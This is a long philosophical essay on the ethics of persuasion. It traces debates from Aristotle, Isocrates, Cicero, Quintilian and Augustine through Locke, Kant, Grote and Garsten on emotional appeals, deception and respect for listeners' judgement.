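Dow defends this surprising use of the word "rhetoric" by looking at what speeches were for. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle places rhetoric under politics, whose aim is the human good. A city needs good verdicts, and speakers give jurors the reasons they need to reach them. Dow reads the comparison with the ruler in the same way. A carpenter uses a ruler to find out whether his work is straight, and he can't do that if he bends it. Likewise, a verdict from a warped juror doesn't confirm that the speaker was right. This explains why the city should object to warped jurors, but many speakers, such as a guilty man on trial for his life, don't want to know whether they are right and would welcome a juror warped in their favor.

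On this account, emotion belongs to rhetoric only when it gives listeners a proper ground for their verdict. The apparent ban on emotional appeals in the first chapter is then narrower than it looks. According to a review of Dow's 2015 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he takes "slander, pity, anger" to refer to ready-made passages in the handbooks, which speakers could insert into the introduction of any speech, whatever the case was about.

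Dow illustrates the proper use of emotion with Sojourner Truth's speech at an 1851 women's convention in Akron, Ohio. Truth told her audience that she had ploughed, reaped and husked as much as any man. She then asked why, if a man's mind holds a quart and a woman's only a pint, a woman can't have her little pint full. In Dow's reconstruction, the facts about women's work lead listeners to admire them, and the contrast with how men treat them produces indignation. The indignation supplies the premise that this treatment is unjust, from which listeners conclude that they shouldn't oppose votes for women. They are justified in believing this only if they actually draw the conclusion from the premises, the emotion itself rests on good evidence, and they accept what the emotion represents as true rather than merely imagine it. Dow adds that a ban on emotional speech would favour white middle-class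 men in public debate, because other people often have a less dispassionate style.

Rapp gives emotion a smaller part. He thinks Aristotle criticises the handbook writers for dealing mostly with something supplementary and for using prefabricated formulas that inevitably led them off the subject. Argument is central, and the speaker's character and the listeners' emotions mostly help get it across. Jurors who are fond of the young man's family, for example, might ignore good evidence against him until the potter's speech cools their affection.

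On both accounts, the jurors' anger is appropriate if the potter's story is true. Aristotle says elsewhere in the *Rhetoric* that a blow counts as insolence only if the striker meant to humiliate his victim or to enjoy himself. The potter has to prove such a motive anyway, and the facts that prove it also make the jurors angry. For Dow, their anger includes the judgement that the blow was an undeserved insult, and the verdict follows from that judgement. For Rapp, the witnesses and the argument establish the insult, and anger keeps the jurors from dismissing it as horseplay.

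It is hard for Dow to explain what anger adds. He agrees with the philosopher Michael Brady that emotions are not extra evidence. If a bull with sharp horns is charging at me, my fear gives me no further reason to think it is dangerous. By the same reasoning, a juror who calmly believes that the young man humiliated the potter has all the grounds an angry juror has. If the angry juror votes for a heavier penalty, his grounds don't account for the difference. Lauritzen would answer that the calm juror hasn't fully understood the insult, because emotion is part of understanding anything that concerns value. This is plausible and may be what Aristotle believed, but he doesn't argue for it in the *Rhetoric*.

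Now suppose nobody hit the potter and he is suing only for the price of his jars. He tells the jurors, truthfully, that the young man calls their daily pay a beggar's wage. He has met all of Aristotle's conditions for arousing anger, since the jurors are poor, the man who slighted them is in front of them, and the slight is real. Their anger is justified, but it has nothing to do with whether the young man paid for the jars. Dow can object precisely that the insult gives them no reason to think he owes the money. Rapp would also reject the appeal, but he has to rely more heavily on the rule against speaking outside the subject. If emotion is there to help a sound argument get a hearing, and the jurors are too bored to follow the potter's accounts, the insult might help them reach the right verdict.

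Anger produced by a lie can also be relevant. Suppose that in the original case the young man didn't laugh, but a friend of the potter swears that he did. Laughter bears directly on the charge of insolence, and jurors who believe a respectable witness have a good reason to be angry. Under Dow's definition, a proper ground requires premises that the listeners are likely to accept and that would support the verdict if they were true. The lie meets both conditions. Dow accepts this kind of consequence. He says that Aristotelian rhetoric may justify a judgement only from the listener's point of view, and that a speaker can still do harm with it by presenting one side of an issue or distorting the weight of the considerations.

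Of the two, Dow better explains why irrelevant anger is a fault. But it is hard to believe that Aristotle kept to Dow's standard throughout Book II, where he never discusses whether the emotions a speaker arouses are appropriate. He also lists arguments that only seem to prove their conclusions. He may have meant the list to help speakers recognise such arguments when their opponents use them, but a dishonest speaker could use it just as easily.

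### Aristotle on misuse

Aristotle knew that speakers abused their skill. In the *Politics* he describes demagogues whose conduct brought down democracies. He also held that rhetoric helps a speaker find what is persuasive on either side of a question, so he could not claim that a wicked speaker has failed to master it, a view some readers attribute to Plato. Book I of the *Rhetoric* gives four arguments for teaching the subject.

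Aristotle's shortest defense of rhetoric is that people can misuse strength, health, wealth, military command and every other good thing except virtue. This is true whether or not anyone gets to reply to the speaker, but it doesn't protect anybody. The comparison with strength also overlooks that a city can try a violent man before jurors whom his strength doesn't affect, whereas someone who misuses rhetoric in court misuses it on the jurors themselves.

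Aristotle's main reassurance is his belief that truth and justice are by nature easier to argue for. He thinks that if the wrong side wins a case, the speakers on the right side are to blame. Truth does have some advantages in a trial. If the potter's friend is lying, he must invent the laugh and keep his story consistent, while the craftsmen who stood nearby need only remember what happened. But these advantages help only when the jurors hear both sides and compare them. If only the potter speaks, the false story may be the best one they hear. Even with two speakers, the advantages are lost if the jurors have already surrendered to one of them.

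The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article presses this point against Dow, who calls Aristotle's belief in the greater persuasiveness of truth optimistic. The reviewer argues that if this belief is only an attitude of Aristotle's and not part of his argument, Dow's norms have no basis. That goes too far, because a reason can be good even when it fails to persuade. But without the belief as a premise, Aristotle would lose his assurance that rhetoric does more good than harm when everyone may learn it.

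Aristotle also says that a speaker should be able to argue both sides of a question, so that he can see how the matter really stands and refute anyone who argues unfairly. He doesn't mean that we should persuade people of both sides, since we must not persuade them of what is wrong. The young man can expose a false appeal to anger more easily if he knows how the potter produced it and under which heading it is weakest. But this helps him only if he gets to speak and has had some training. Athenians paid for such training, and if the rich young man had studied rhetoric and the potter had not, teaching it would have made the trial less fair.

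Aristotle's last argument concerns self-defence. He finds it absurd to be ashamed of being unable to defend oneself with one's body but not of being unable to do so with speech, which is more distinctive of human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article suggests that he may have been addressing philosophers who thought rhetoric beneath them. Philosophers had reason to care about self-defence, since Athens had put Socrates to death. Someone who wants to defend himself needs a turn to speak and jurors who will consider what he says.

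In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates kept to the subject at his trial, refused to beg for pity, and lost. We can use Aristotle's principles to blame either the way he spoke or the jurors who failed to judge. Socrates himself blamed the lack of time, telling the jurors that he would have persuaded them if Athenian law had given a capital trial more than one day.

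## The good speaker as a safeguard, from Isocrates to Augustine

About forty-five years after Socrates' trial, Isocrates wrote the *Antidosis*, a speech defending himself in an imaginary trial. He was eighty-two and had taught rhetoric in Athens for decades. He had lost a real lawsuit over who should pay for a warship, and he complains that his opponent ignored the merits of the case and talked about Isocrates' clever speaking, his wealth and the number of his pupils. So he invented an accuser called Lysimachus and answered the charge that he corrupted the young by teaching them to win unjust cases.

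Isocrates argued that the ambition to speak well makes people better. Cicero and Quintilian in Rome also defended rhetoric by appealing to the speaker's goodness, as did Augustine, with a large reservation. On this view, a speaker may fit his words to his listeners as long as he is a good man.

### Isocrates and the ambition to speak well

Isocrates thought that a speaker must adapt to each occasion and that nobody can write down rules for doing so. *Isocrates' doctrine as evidenced in his own speeches* collects his remarks on the subject. In *Against the Sophists*, he mocks teachers who treat speaking like spelling. Letters never change, and everyone uses them in the same way, but words that served one speaker well may be useless to the next. In the *Antidosis*, he says that no system of knowledge can cover the occasions for speaking. A student learns the forms of speech from a teacher,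 practises combining them, and gets better at judging what a situation calls for. Isocrates ranks natural ability first and lessons last. He says that someone who had mastered every lesson but lacked confidence couldn't utter a word in front of a crowd.

Plato had refused to call rhetoric an art until its teachers could match speeches to souls and explain why they worked. Isocrates settles for good guesswork and calls a man wise if his guesses usually lead to the best course. This leaves a teacher with few rules about what to say or avoid saying, so Isocrates relies on the speaker's intentions instead. In the *Panegyricus*, he says that an accuser and an adviser may use the same harsh words, the accuser to injure and the adviser to help. In *On the Peace*, he tells the Athenians that anyone who cares about the city should choose useful speeches over agreeable ones. People let doctors burn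 and cut them to escape worse pain, he says, so they should also put up with a speaker who rebukes them.

Isocrates says that no art can implant justice in a depraved nature, but he thinks the desire to persuade improves people. A speaker who wants praise will choose great and honourable causes over petty quarrels. He will look for the finest examples of human conduct to illustrate them, and long familiarity with these examples will affect how he lives. He will also try to earn a good name, because people believe a man they respect, and his life persuades them more than his words do.

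Isocrates himself provides much of the case against this. In his advice to Nicocles, a king in Cyprus, he says that writers who want to win over a crowd must say whatever pleases it and avoid giving advice. If that is so, the ambition to persuade will turn many speakers into flatterers. In the *Antidosis*, which he wrote because he thought the Athenians had misjudged him, he complains that slander makes people respect liars and treat innocent men as criminals. A speaker can therefore have a reputation for honesty without being honest. His point about examples is stronger, since someone who spends years writing about honourable conduct may well absorb some of it, though he may also just learn which examples audiences like.

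### Antonius and his judges

Cicero, the leading Roman orator, wrote *De Oratore* in 55 BC as a conversation set in 91 BC among the great speakers of his youth. The main speaker in Book 2 is Marcus Antonius, a celebrated defence advocate and the grandfather of Mark Antony. He says that people decide far more questions out of hatred, love, hope or fear than out of regard for truth or law. He therefore thinks the speaker's most important task is to win the hearer's favour and make him act on impulse rather than judgement.

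Before a difficult case, Antonius tries to find out what the judges think, what they expect, which side they favour and where a speech could most easily lead them. He compares himself to a careful doctor, who learns both what is wrong with a patient and how the patient's body behaves in health before prescribing anything. If the judges already lean his way, he goes along with them. If they are impartial, he has to work harder, but he is confident that eloquence can move them.

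Wisse (1989), in *Ethos and Pathos from Aristotle to Cicero*, explains when an advocate could do this research. The first phase of a Roman trial usually took several days, and a defendant often had several advocates. The one who spoke last, whose task was to work on the judges' feelings, had plenty of time to watch their reactions. Wisse thinks Antonius wants an advocate to plan his speech around what he has noticed rather than improvise. Aristotle had left knowledge of individuals to experience, and Antonius, an experienced advocate, studied the particular judges who would vote on his client's case.

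Antonius illustrates his method with his defence of Gaius Norbanus. As tribune, Norbanus had been at the centre of a riot against Caepio, a general whose flight had cost Rome an army. During the riot, a stone hit the leading man in the Senate. A young orator named Sulpicius later prosecuted Norbanus for treason. Antonius began timidly, asking the court only to excuse him for defending a man who had served under him as quaestor, or financial officer. He then argued that some seditions had done good, since without them the Romans would never have driven out their kings, and that no popular anger had been more just than the anger at Caepio.

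Once the judges had accepted that, he attacked Caepio. Some of the judges were mourning friends who had died with the army. They were also knights, members of the wealthy class below the senators, and had a grudge against Caepio over the right to sit on juries. Finally, Antonius spoke gently about his age and his services, and reminded them that he had never asked a court for anything for himself. He hurried over the law of treason, which the judges had to apply, and won. He says he beat Sulpicius by exciting the judges' passions rather than by informing them.

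Aristotle would have called much of this speaking outside the subject. The lost army may help explain why the crowd was angry, but the knights' grudge about juries has nothing to do with whether Norbanus committed treason. Earlier in the book, Cicero has the elderly Catulus courteously contrast the generations. Catulus says that advocates of his day received verdicts from the judges after winning only as much goodwill as the judges allowed, and never extorted them by eloquence.

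Antonius bases his claim to honesty on his feelings. He swears that he has never tried to arouse grief, pity or hatred in a court without feeling the emotion himself. When he defended Manius Aquilius, a former consul, he wept as he tore open the old man's clothing to show the man's battle scars. He says the gesture would have been ridiculous without real grief.

Antonius's tears were probably real, but they were no evidence that Aquilius was innocent. Aquilius was on trial for extortion, and Cicero says in another speech that many witnesses had proved his greed and that the court let him off because he had fought bravely. Antonius explains that the language that moves an audience moves the speaker even more, and says he has seen an actor's eyes blaze behind the mask in a part the man played every day. An advocate can therefore weep sincerely for whichever side he takes, and the judges can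 learn from his tears only that the speech is working.

Wisse adds a moral reason for Antonius's emotion, *fides*, the loyalty a Roman advocate owed his client. Antonius says that an advocate who wants people to think him honest can't treat even a complete stranger as a stranger once he has taken that person's case. This loyalty is a virtue, but it is directed at the client. Wisse takes seriously an ancient report that Antonius never published his speeches, so that he could deny having said something if it became inconvenient in a later defence. Cicero wrote in *On Duties* that an advocate may defend a guilty man, since the public wants it, custom permits it and humanity accepts it.

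In Book 3, Cicero has his other main speaker, Crassus, warn that teaching eloquence to people who lack integrity and good sense is like arming madmen. According to *A New History of Classical Rhetoric*, Cicero's answer to this danger is an ideal orator who has studied philosophy, law and history and is a morally good man. But Antonius was no madman, and many Romans would have thought him honourable because he did everything he could for a client, including misdirecting the judges.

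### Quintilian's good man

In the *Institutio Oratoria*, finished around 95 AD, Quintilian adopts the elder Cato's definition of the orator as a good man skilled in speaking. He says that a bad man cannot be an orator, however eloquent, because rhetoric is the science of speaking well and only a good man can speak well.

Quintilian claims Plato's support for the view that an orator must be a good man. To critics who quoted the *Gorgias* against rhetoric, he replies that Plato wrote some dialogues to refute opponents and others to teach. He takes Socrates to be attacking rhetoric as people practised it at the time. He points out that Socrates also says in the *Gorgias* that a true orator must be just, and he thinks Plato is clearer still in the *Phaedrus*, where the art is incomplete without knowledge of justice. He adds that a man who despised oratory would hardly have written a defence speech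 for Socrates.

Quintilian is right to separate the practice Plato attacked from rhetoric itself. But in the *Phaedrus* Plato asks only that the speaker have knowledge of justice, and the dialogue's image of the unruly horse shows that this knowledge does not guarantee just conduct. Quintilian needs the orator to be just, and he can get this from Plato only by ignoring the difference between knowing justice and being just.

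Quintilian also has arguments of his own that bad men can't be eloquent. A mind busy with wickedness, he says, has no more room for study than a field of brambles has for crops, and people who say what they don't believe always give themselves away. Some critics objected that Demosthenes and Cicero were the most admired orators of Greece and Rome, yet their enemies had questioned their characters. Quintilian defends both men but concedes that they may have fallen short of perfect virtue. He says that, strictly speaking, he is still looking for the orator Cicero was looking for, which implies that no audience had yet had the protection of a perfectly virtuous speaker.

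Quintilian's own career shows that good character does not always keep a speaker from flattery when he adapts to a listener. *A New History of Classical Rhetoric* mentions that Quintilian scorned the philosophers as antisocial and enjoyed the patronage of the emperor Domitian, who expelled them from Rome. In Book 10 of the *Institutio*, Quintilian writes that the gods thought it was not enough for Domitian to be the greatest of poets. He may have had no safe alternative, and it would be harsh to call him a bad man on this evidence.

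Quintilian also lets the good man stir a judge's emotions, which Aristotle compared to bending a ruler. In Book 6 of the *Institutio Oratoria*, he says that judges who have begun to feel anger or pity take a personal interest in the case and, like lovers who can't judge the beauty of the people they love, stop inquiring into the truth. He offers this as a reason to master emotional appeals. He agrees with Antonius that the speaker must feel the emotion first, saying that only fire can kindle and only moisture can wet. To feel it, he pictures the crime or the suffering so vividly that it seems to be happening in front of him.

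Quintilian allows the good man to deceive as well. He says that an orator who misleads a court is not himself mistaken, and cites Cicero's boast that he had wrapped the judges in darkness when defending Cluentius. His excuse is that uneducated men sit as judges, and a speaker must often deceive them to keep them from going wrong. He points out that even the Stoics, the strictest moralists of antiquity, allowed a wise man to lie, for instance to a sick child for its own good or to a murderer to save his victim. He also thinks a good man would want to win acquittal for someone who had plotted to kill a tyrant, or for a guilty general whose city couldn't win its war without him.

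These examples are persuasive because Quintilian chose cases where the reader already knows the right outcome. In most trials the judges have to find it out, and an advocate who has spent weeks on one side is badly placed to decide that they will get it wrong. The opposing advocate may also be a good man who sincerely misleads them in the other direction. A judge can't check whether a deception is well meant, because it works only if he doesn't notice it. Kant later rejected this defence, holding that good ends do not justify the method.

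### Augustine and unarmed truth

Many early Christians distrusted rhetoric for religious reasons. Paul had told the Corinthians that his preaching did not depend on persuasive words of wisdom, so that their faith would rest on the power of God. Augustine had taught rhetoric before his conversion and later became bishop of Hippo in North Africa. Around 426 he completed *De Doctrina Christiana* (*On Christian Doctrine*) by adding a fourth book on how to preach.

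Augustine argues that eloquence can serve both truth and falsehood. Liars know how to make an audience friendly and attentive, and how to tell their story briefly, clearly and plausibly. If the defenders of truth tell theirs so badly that it bores people, they leave truth unarmed. This is a good reason for preachers to learn to speak well, but it doesn't show that truth will win once both sides have learned. Augustine also warns against eloquent fools, because the more listeners enjoy such a speaker, the more likely they are to think that what is well said must be true.

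Augustine's advice on adapting to an audience is mostly about being understood. In Latin, *os* means "mouth" or "bone" depending on the length of the vowel, and Augustine says that Africans couldn't hear the difference. He tells preachers to say *ossum* for "bone", which was bad Latin, because their hearers would understand it. He also notices a problem Plato had raised about set speeches. In conversation anyone can ask a question, but a congregation keeps quiet out of good manners. So the preacher should watch his listeners, who usually show by their movements whether they have understood, and keep rephrasing the point until they do. Then he should stop or move on. Augustine adds that preachers who recite from memory can't do this.

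Augustine takes from Cicero the rule that a speaker should teach, please and move his hearers. Copeland (2021), in *Emotion and the History of Rhetoric in the Middle Ages*, notes that Augustine's book also passed on Cicero's teaching about levels of style, from the *Orator*. Medieval readers seldom had *De Oratore*, and most of their copies of Quintilian lacked Book 6, so they missed the ancient world's fullest advice on stirring a judge's emotions. They did have Augustine's more restrictive version. He says that teaching is necessary, and that a preacher needs to move people only when they know what they ought to do and still don't do it.

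Augustine's example is a sermon he preached at Caesarea in Mauretania, in what is now Algeria. At a certain time of year the townspeople split into two sides and fought each other with stones for several days, sometimes brother against brother, killing whomever they could. Augustine spoke against the custom as forcefully as he was able. When they applauded, he thought they had understood and enjoyed the sermon, but he didn't believe he had succeeded until he saw them in tears. He reports that eight years or more had passed without another fight, though we have only his word for what ended the custom. The people of Caesarea presumably knew already that killing one's brother was wrong, so they were the sort of audience he thought a preacher should move.

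Augustine agrees with Isocrates that a speaker's life persuades more than his style, but he doesn't make the speaker's goodness a condition of legitimate preaching. He says a bad man who preaches sound doctrine can still help others, although he would help many more if he lived by it. Augustine cares most that the doctrine is true, and he thinks Scripture settles this. A listener who shares Augustine's faith can therefore check a preacher's doctrine against Scripture instead of relying on the preacher's manner. But this is difficult for someone who can't read or who hears Scripture explained only by that preacher. A preacher who is sincerely wrong will also feel as entitled as Augustine did to defend his beliefs with rhetoric.

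### Telling a good speaker from a good imitation

A speaker's goodness can protect listeners only if they have some way to recognise it. Most of what Antonius recommends for winning goodwill is easy to copy, such as a soft voice, a modest expression, and an air of attacking people only because one has to. He says that a client's merits are easier to embellish when they exist than to invent when they don't, which implies that a speaker can invent them. He thinks that feigning passion would take more art, but not that it is impossible.

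Sulpicius is a useful witness to this because he was a trained orator and was watching Antonius closely. In Cicero's dialogue he recalls how timid and hesitant Antonius seemed at the start of the Norbanus case, and says he first thought the court would merely forgive Antonius for defending a friend. He began to worry when the argument turned, while others still suspected nothing. Cicero wrote the scene decades later, so it isn't a record of the trial, but he evidently thought it believable that an expert would see through the performance late and that the judges wouldn't see through it at all.

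Quintilian was probably wrong to be confident that insincerity always shows. He would have remembered the speakers whose pretence he noticed and counted those who fooled him as sincere.

Listeners can judge a speaker better if they know him apart from his speeches. Isocrates' neighbours could watch how he treated his pupils and handled his debts, and Augustine's congregation saw him week after week. This favours honest speakers, since it is harder to pretend for thirty years than for an afternoon. It helps less with a stranger, or with someone whose private life nobody sees.

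Listeners can be misled even when they rightly believe that the speaker is a good man. The judges at Norbanus's trial knew that Antonius had held Rome's highest offices and had risked himself for his friends. They were right to respect him, and he used their respect to win the case without answering the charge. To rely on a good man's word, listeners also have to know whether he owes his loyalty to them or to someone else.

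### What a good speaker may know about his listeners

None of these four writers says there is anything about his audience that a good speaker should not find out. Isocrates thinks occasions for speaking are too varied to study systematically, but he does not object to studying them. Antonius collects everything he can. If anything, good character gives a speaker reasons to learn more, just as a conscientious doctor asks more questions than a careless one.

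The doctor comparison fits Antonius badly, however. A doctor examines a patient to help that patient, who has usually asked him to, whereas Antonius examines the judges, unasked, to help Norbanus. If they had learned that he was counting on their grief for dead friends, many would have resented it, and his excellent motives toward his client would not have comforted them much.

Augustine's preacher is closer to the doctor. He watches his listeners for signs that they are lost so that he can make himself clearer, and they would probably be glad to know it. For this he needs to know very little about them, and nothing about their grudges. That limit comes from the task of teaching, so it would apply equally to a good preacher and to a bad one who only wanted to be understood. At Caesarea, where Augustine wanted his listeners to weep, he presumably had to know more, including what would move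 those particular families to tears.

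## Locke and Kant against the art of persuasion, and the replies

Quintilian allowed a good man to deceive a court for its own good. John Locke and Immanuel Kant rejected this excuse because they assessed persuasion by its effect on the listener's judgement, whatever the speaker intended. On their view, the judges who acquitted Norbanus could have objected to how Antonius's speech led them to that verdict without deciding whether Antonius was an honourable man.

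### Locke on figures of speech

Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), gives language three purposes: to make one person's ideas known to another, to do it quickly and easily, and to convey knowledge of things. He considers any use of words that fails in one of these an abuse. Many of his examples come from scholars trained in formal disputation, where whoever had the last word won. They learned to blur the meanings of words so that they always had something left to say. Locke remarks that a man of ordinary ability often understands a law well enough on his own but no longer does after consulting an expert.

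Locke lists figurative speech as the seventh abuse of words. He doesn't mind it in writing meant to please, but when people want to speak of things as they are, he allows only order and clearness. The rest of rhetoric, he says, serves only to "insinuate wrong ideas, move the passions, and thereby mislead the judgment", and its devices are "perfect cheats".

Locke goes further than Aristotle, who agreed that emotions change judgements but objected mainly to speakers who aroused them with matter outside the subject. Locke offers no argument that a judgement moved by passion must be wrong. He seems to assume it, perhaps because he is thinking of speakers who have no better way to win.

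Locke's own figures of speech count against such a broad ban. He compares a man who has complex ideas but no names for them to a bookseller whose volumes lie in the warehouse unbound and without titles, so he can show customers only loose sheets. This explains the difficulty faster than a literal description would, and Locke says that conveying ideas quickly is one of the purposes of language. A few pages later he jokes that eloquence, like "the fair sex", is too attractive for anyone to speak against it. With this comparison he slips in an opinion about women that he never defends. A reader who wants to avoid being deceived has to ask whether the likeness in each figure is real, and a rule against all figures would also exclude useful ones like the bookseller comparison.

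Locke also leaves a large gap by banning these devices only from discourse that claims to inform or instruct. He says that oratory may make them "laudable or allowable" in harangues and popular addresses. But a crowd listening to a harangue in favour of a war has more to lose from bad judgement than the reader of a treatise on botany. Locke may have allowed the exception out of resignation, since he complains in the same passage that people enjoy being deceived.

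Locke says nothing directly about fitting a speech to its listener, but order and clearness depend on who is listening. An order that suits a geometer would confuse a child. So Locke must allow a speaker to study his listeners at least enough to be clear to them.

### Kant on winning a verdict too early

Kant discusses oratory in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), where he compares the fine arts and ranks poetry first. In his account, poets and orators both appeal to the imagination, but the poet does so openly. The poet promises only an entertaining play of ideas and gives the mind something serious to think about, while the orator announces serious business and then conducts it as if it were play.

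Kant doesn't object to speaking well. He counts force and elegance of speech among the fine arts. He condemns what he calls the *ars oratoria*, the art of the orator, which he defines as playing on people's weaknesses for one's own purposes. His case against it comes to five steps:

1. When people decide a point of law, someone's rights or what their duty is, they should weigh the matter and reach a verdict of their own.
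2. The orator's art wins them over to the speaker's side "before they have weighed the matter".
3. A verdict won in this way is not free, and it loses its weight when they reflect calmly.
4. The art does harm even when the verdict is correct, because people should do what is right on the ground that it is right.
5. A clear concept with lively illustrations influences people enough, so nobody needs the art.

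Kant concludes that the art of persuasion belongs neither in the courtroom nor in the pulpit. He adds that it can just as easily make vice and error look good, and that it leaves listeners suspecting trickery.

The second step fits Antonius's defence of Norbanus very well. Kant says that oratory moves people "like machines", and Antonius made the judges angry with Caepio and hurried over the law of treason, so they reached a verdict without weighing the question in front of them.

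The fourth step answers Quintilian. Suppose a juror acquits an innocent man because the man's children are crying. The verdict is correct, but the juror has acted on the principle of acquitting people whose children cry, and the next such defendant may be guilty. Kant calls this an injury to the listener's maxims, the principles on which he acts. He also has a more demanding reason, his doctrine that an action has moral worth only if we do it because it is right. A reader who doubts that doctrine can still accept the first reason, because the juror is now easier to fool.

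Kant exaggerates in the third step when he says that such a verdict must lose all its weight on reflection. The juror might read the evidence later and find that the man was innocent. In that case his original reason loses its weight, but the verdict does not. Still, Kant has found a useful test, which is whether a listener who has thought it over would stand by his decision and be content with how he reached it. A juror can apply this test only after the defendant has been freed or imprisoned.

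The fifth step is the weakest. Kant offers no evidence that clear concepts and good examples are enough to persuade people. The townspeople of Caesarea presumably had a clear concept of killing one's brother, and it did not stop them. If Kant is wrong about this, an honest speaker will sometimes have to choose between persuading people and leaving their judgement free. Kant would leave it free, and some good causes would fail as a result.

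### Which adaptations Kant condemns

Kant doesn't go through the ways of fitting a speech to a listener, but his argument implies a verdict on most of them.

| What the speaker does | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explains a point to a beginner with an example he already knows | Allowed | The example makes the concept clear, and the beginner can then judge it. |
| Uses the listener's everyday words and goes at his pace | Allowed | This also serves clearness. |
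| Answers the objection this listener is likely to raise | Allowed | The listener has more to weigh. |
| Starts from a relevant opinion that both of them hold | Allowed | The speaker offers a reason he accepts himself. |
| Starts from an opinion he thinks false, because the listener holds it | Condemned | He exploits the listener's mistake. |
| Arouses a grudge, grief or vanity before coming to the evidence | Condemned | The listener takes sides too early. |
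| Waits until the listener is tired or flattered before asking for an answer | Condemned | He has chosen the moment when the listener will weigh least. |

Under the two verdicts on shared and false opinions, only part of Aristotle's method is acceptable. Aristotle's speaker may tell a man with two bad neighbours that nothing is more annoying than having neighbours, whether or not the speaker believes it. Kant would allow this only if the speaker believed it.

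Leeten (2019), in *Kant and the Problem of "True Eloquence"*, thinks Kant was much stricter than this table suggests. He argues that Kant was attacking Johann Christoph Gottsched, whose textbooks dominated the teaching of rhetoric in German schools and universities when Kant was a student. Gottsched distinguished "true eloquence", which persuades by sound reasons, from "false eloquence", which uses reasons that only seem to prove something. He expected speakers to understand their listeners' emotions and relied on good intentions to keep them from misusing that knowledge. This is an eighteenth-century version of the good-speaker argument, and Kant rejects it when he says the orator's art deserves no respect however good its purpose. Leeten also notes that Gottsched credits Cicero with Cato's phrase about the good man skilled in speaking, and that Kant makes the same mistake.

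Leeten concludes that Kant rejected any method of speaking by rules, because someone who follows rules for changing minds treats other people as material for a technique. Kant's ideal speaker has insight, a command of language and a real sympathy for what is good, and he persuades "without art". Leeten admits that such a speaker is not guaranteed to succeed. Leeten is arguing against Scott Stroud, who finds in Kant an "educative rhetoric" that moves people towards virtue without coercing them.

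The shared mistake about Cicero is good evidence that Kant had school rhetoric in mind, and Leeten is probably right that Kant thought no textbook could produce a good speaker. But Leeten's reading creates a problem for ordinary teaching. A teacher who tries two examples on her pupils and keeps the one they understand is following a rule about what works. Kant himself recommends lively illustrations, and it is hard to see how anyone could choose them without thinking about their effect. Kant's complaint about verdicts won too early doesn't apply to this teacher, since her pupils can't weigh a claim until they understand it.

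### Grote's defence of the sophists

Kant says in a footnote that oratory reached its height in both Athens and Rome when the state was hastening to its decay and genuine patriotism was over. The remark about patriotism is harsh toward Demosthenes, who took poison to escape the Macedonians, and Cicero, whom Mark Antony had killed for speaking against him. Orators also have more to speak about when a state is in danger, so the decline may explain the oratory rather than the reverse.

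In 1850, George Grote published the best-known defence of the Athenian teachers of rhetoric in his *History of Greece*. He had campaigned in Parliament for the secret ballot, and he admired Athenian democracy more than most earlier historians, many of whom had blamed the sophists for corrupting Athens. Grote denied that the city had become more corrupt. He thought the Athenians were morally and politically better at the end of the fifth century than at the time of the battle of Marathon in 490 BC, citing, among other things, how they behaved when they restored their democracy.

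Grote also denied that the sophists were a school, arguing that they shared a profession but no doctrine or method that could have corrupted anyone. Athenians used the word "sophist" for clever and learned men, including Socrates. More than fifty years after Socrates' death, the orator Aeschines reminded a jury that they had executed "Socrates the sophist". According to Grote, Plato took a word in general use and attached it to the paid teachers he opposed. These teachers prepared young Athenians for an active life in the city as it was, while Plato wanted to reform the city from the ground up. Grote thought it unreasonable to condemn ordinary teachers for not being reformers.

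Grote's defence undermines the familiar contrast between the honest philosopher and the sophist who deals in tricks. If "sophist" was the name of a trade, the word describes how a man earned his living, not whether he misled anyone. A set speech still differs somewhat from a conversation in questions and answers, but Protagoras, a sophist, could do both, and so could Socrates in the *Phaedrus*. Separating proper persuasion from improper therefore requires looking at particular speeches.

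Grote shows that the sophists had no shared programme of deception, but individual sophists could still have taught deceptive techniques, and Gorgias boasted of what speech could do to a soul. Grote also had to rely heavily on Plato, because most of what the sophists wrote is lost. His argument doesn't answer Kant's, since Kant condemns the art of persuasion whoever practises it. By Kant's standard, Socrates' first speech about love is as bad as anything Thrasymachus taught.

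### Garsten on respecting the listener's judgement

The political theorist Bryan Garsten, in *Saving Persuasion* (2006), defends rhetoric against Kant more directly. He wants a politics in which people try to change one another's minds by appealing to reason, passions and sometimes even prejudices. He argues that the appeals that look most dangerous can also draw out a listener's capacity for good judgement.

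Garsten thinks that Kant, like Thomas Hobbes and Jean-Jacques Rousseau before him, distrusted the judgement of ordinary people and wanted them to defer to some higher standard. Hobbes doubted that people shared any criterion of judgement and wanted a sovereign to decide. Rousseau wanted citizens to consult their consciences rather than listen to one another. Kant relied on reasoning that does not depend on what other people say. Garsten disagrees with all three, holding that people judge with the opinions and feelings they already have. A speaker who starts from these has to pay attention to his listeners, he argues, whereas one who sets them aside asks his listeners to accept somebody else's view of what is reasonable.

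Garsten's *Rhetoric and Human Separateness* (2013) draws support from Aristotle's account of deliberation, in which we take advice on important matters because we don't always trust ourselves. Other people make suggestions, but we remain the judges of them. Garsten contrasts this with slavery, which erases the separateness of persons, and compares it with friendship, which preserves it. He takes from Cicero the idea that an orator must have some faith that the public will eventually recognise what is good for it. He adds that anyone who lives by persuasion has a stake in keeping it possible, because there will always be another disagreement.

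Cicero is an awkward ally for Garsten. Garsten acknowledges that Cicero called the public an ignorant rabble, and Cicero's character Antonius boasts of winning by exciting the judges instead of informing them. The judges at Norbanus's trial already had their grief for the lost army and their grudge against Caepio, and Antonius had studied both carefully. He started from their existing feelings without respecting their judgement, so Garsten's argument needs some further condition to distinguish respectful persuasion from manipulation.

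So Garsten needs to explain when a listener's judgement remains his own. Casting the vote himself can't be enough, because Norbanus's judges did that. Kant's condition, that the listener must have had the chance to weigh the matter, seems the best candidate. Garsten could adopt it without giving up his defence of passion, because an angry man can weigh evidence if somebody shows it to him.

A 2007 review of *Saving Persuasion* in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* is hostile for a different reason. The reviewer says that Garsten's orators talk to people rather than with them, and points to his long example of Lyndon Johnson's speeches, whose audiences could only listen. This is a fair criticism of a theory that promises to respect other people's opinions, since a speaker learns those opinions more reliably by letting people state them. The reviewer also notes Garsten's view that transparency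 is not always best. That view is harder to reconcile with respect for listeners, who can't judge a speech properly if the speaker conceals what he is doing. The reviewer also hints that Garsten has a hidden political message, but offers little evidence beyond the people Garsten cites and thanks.

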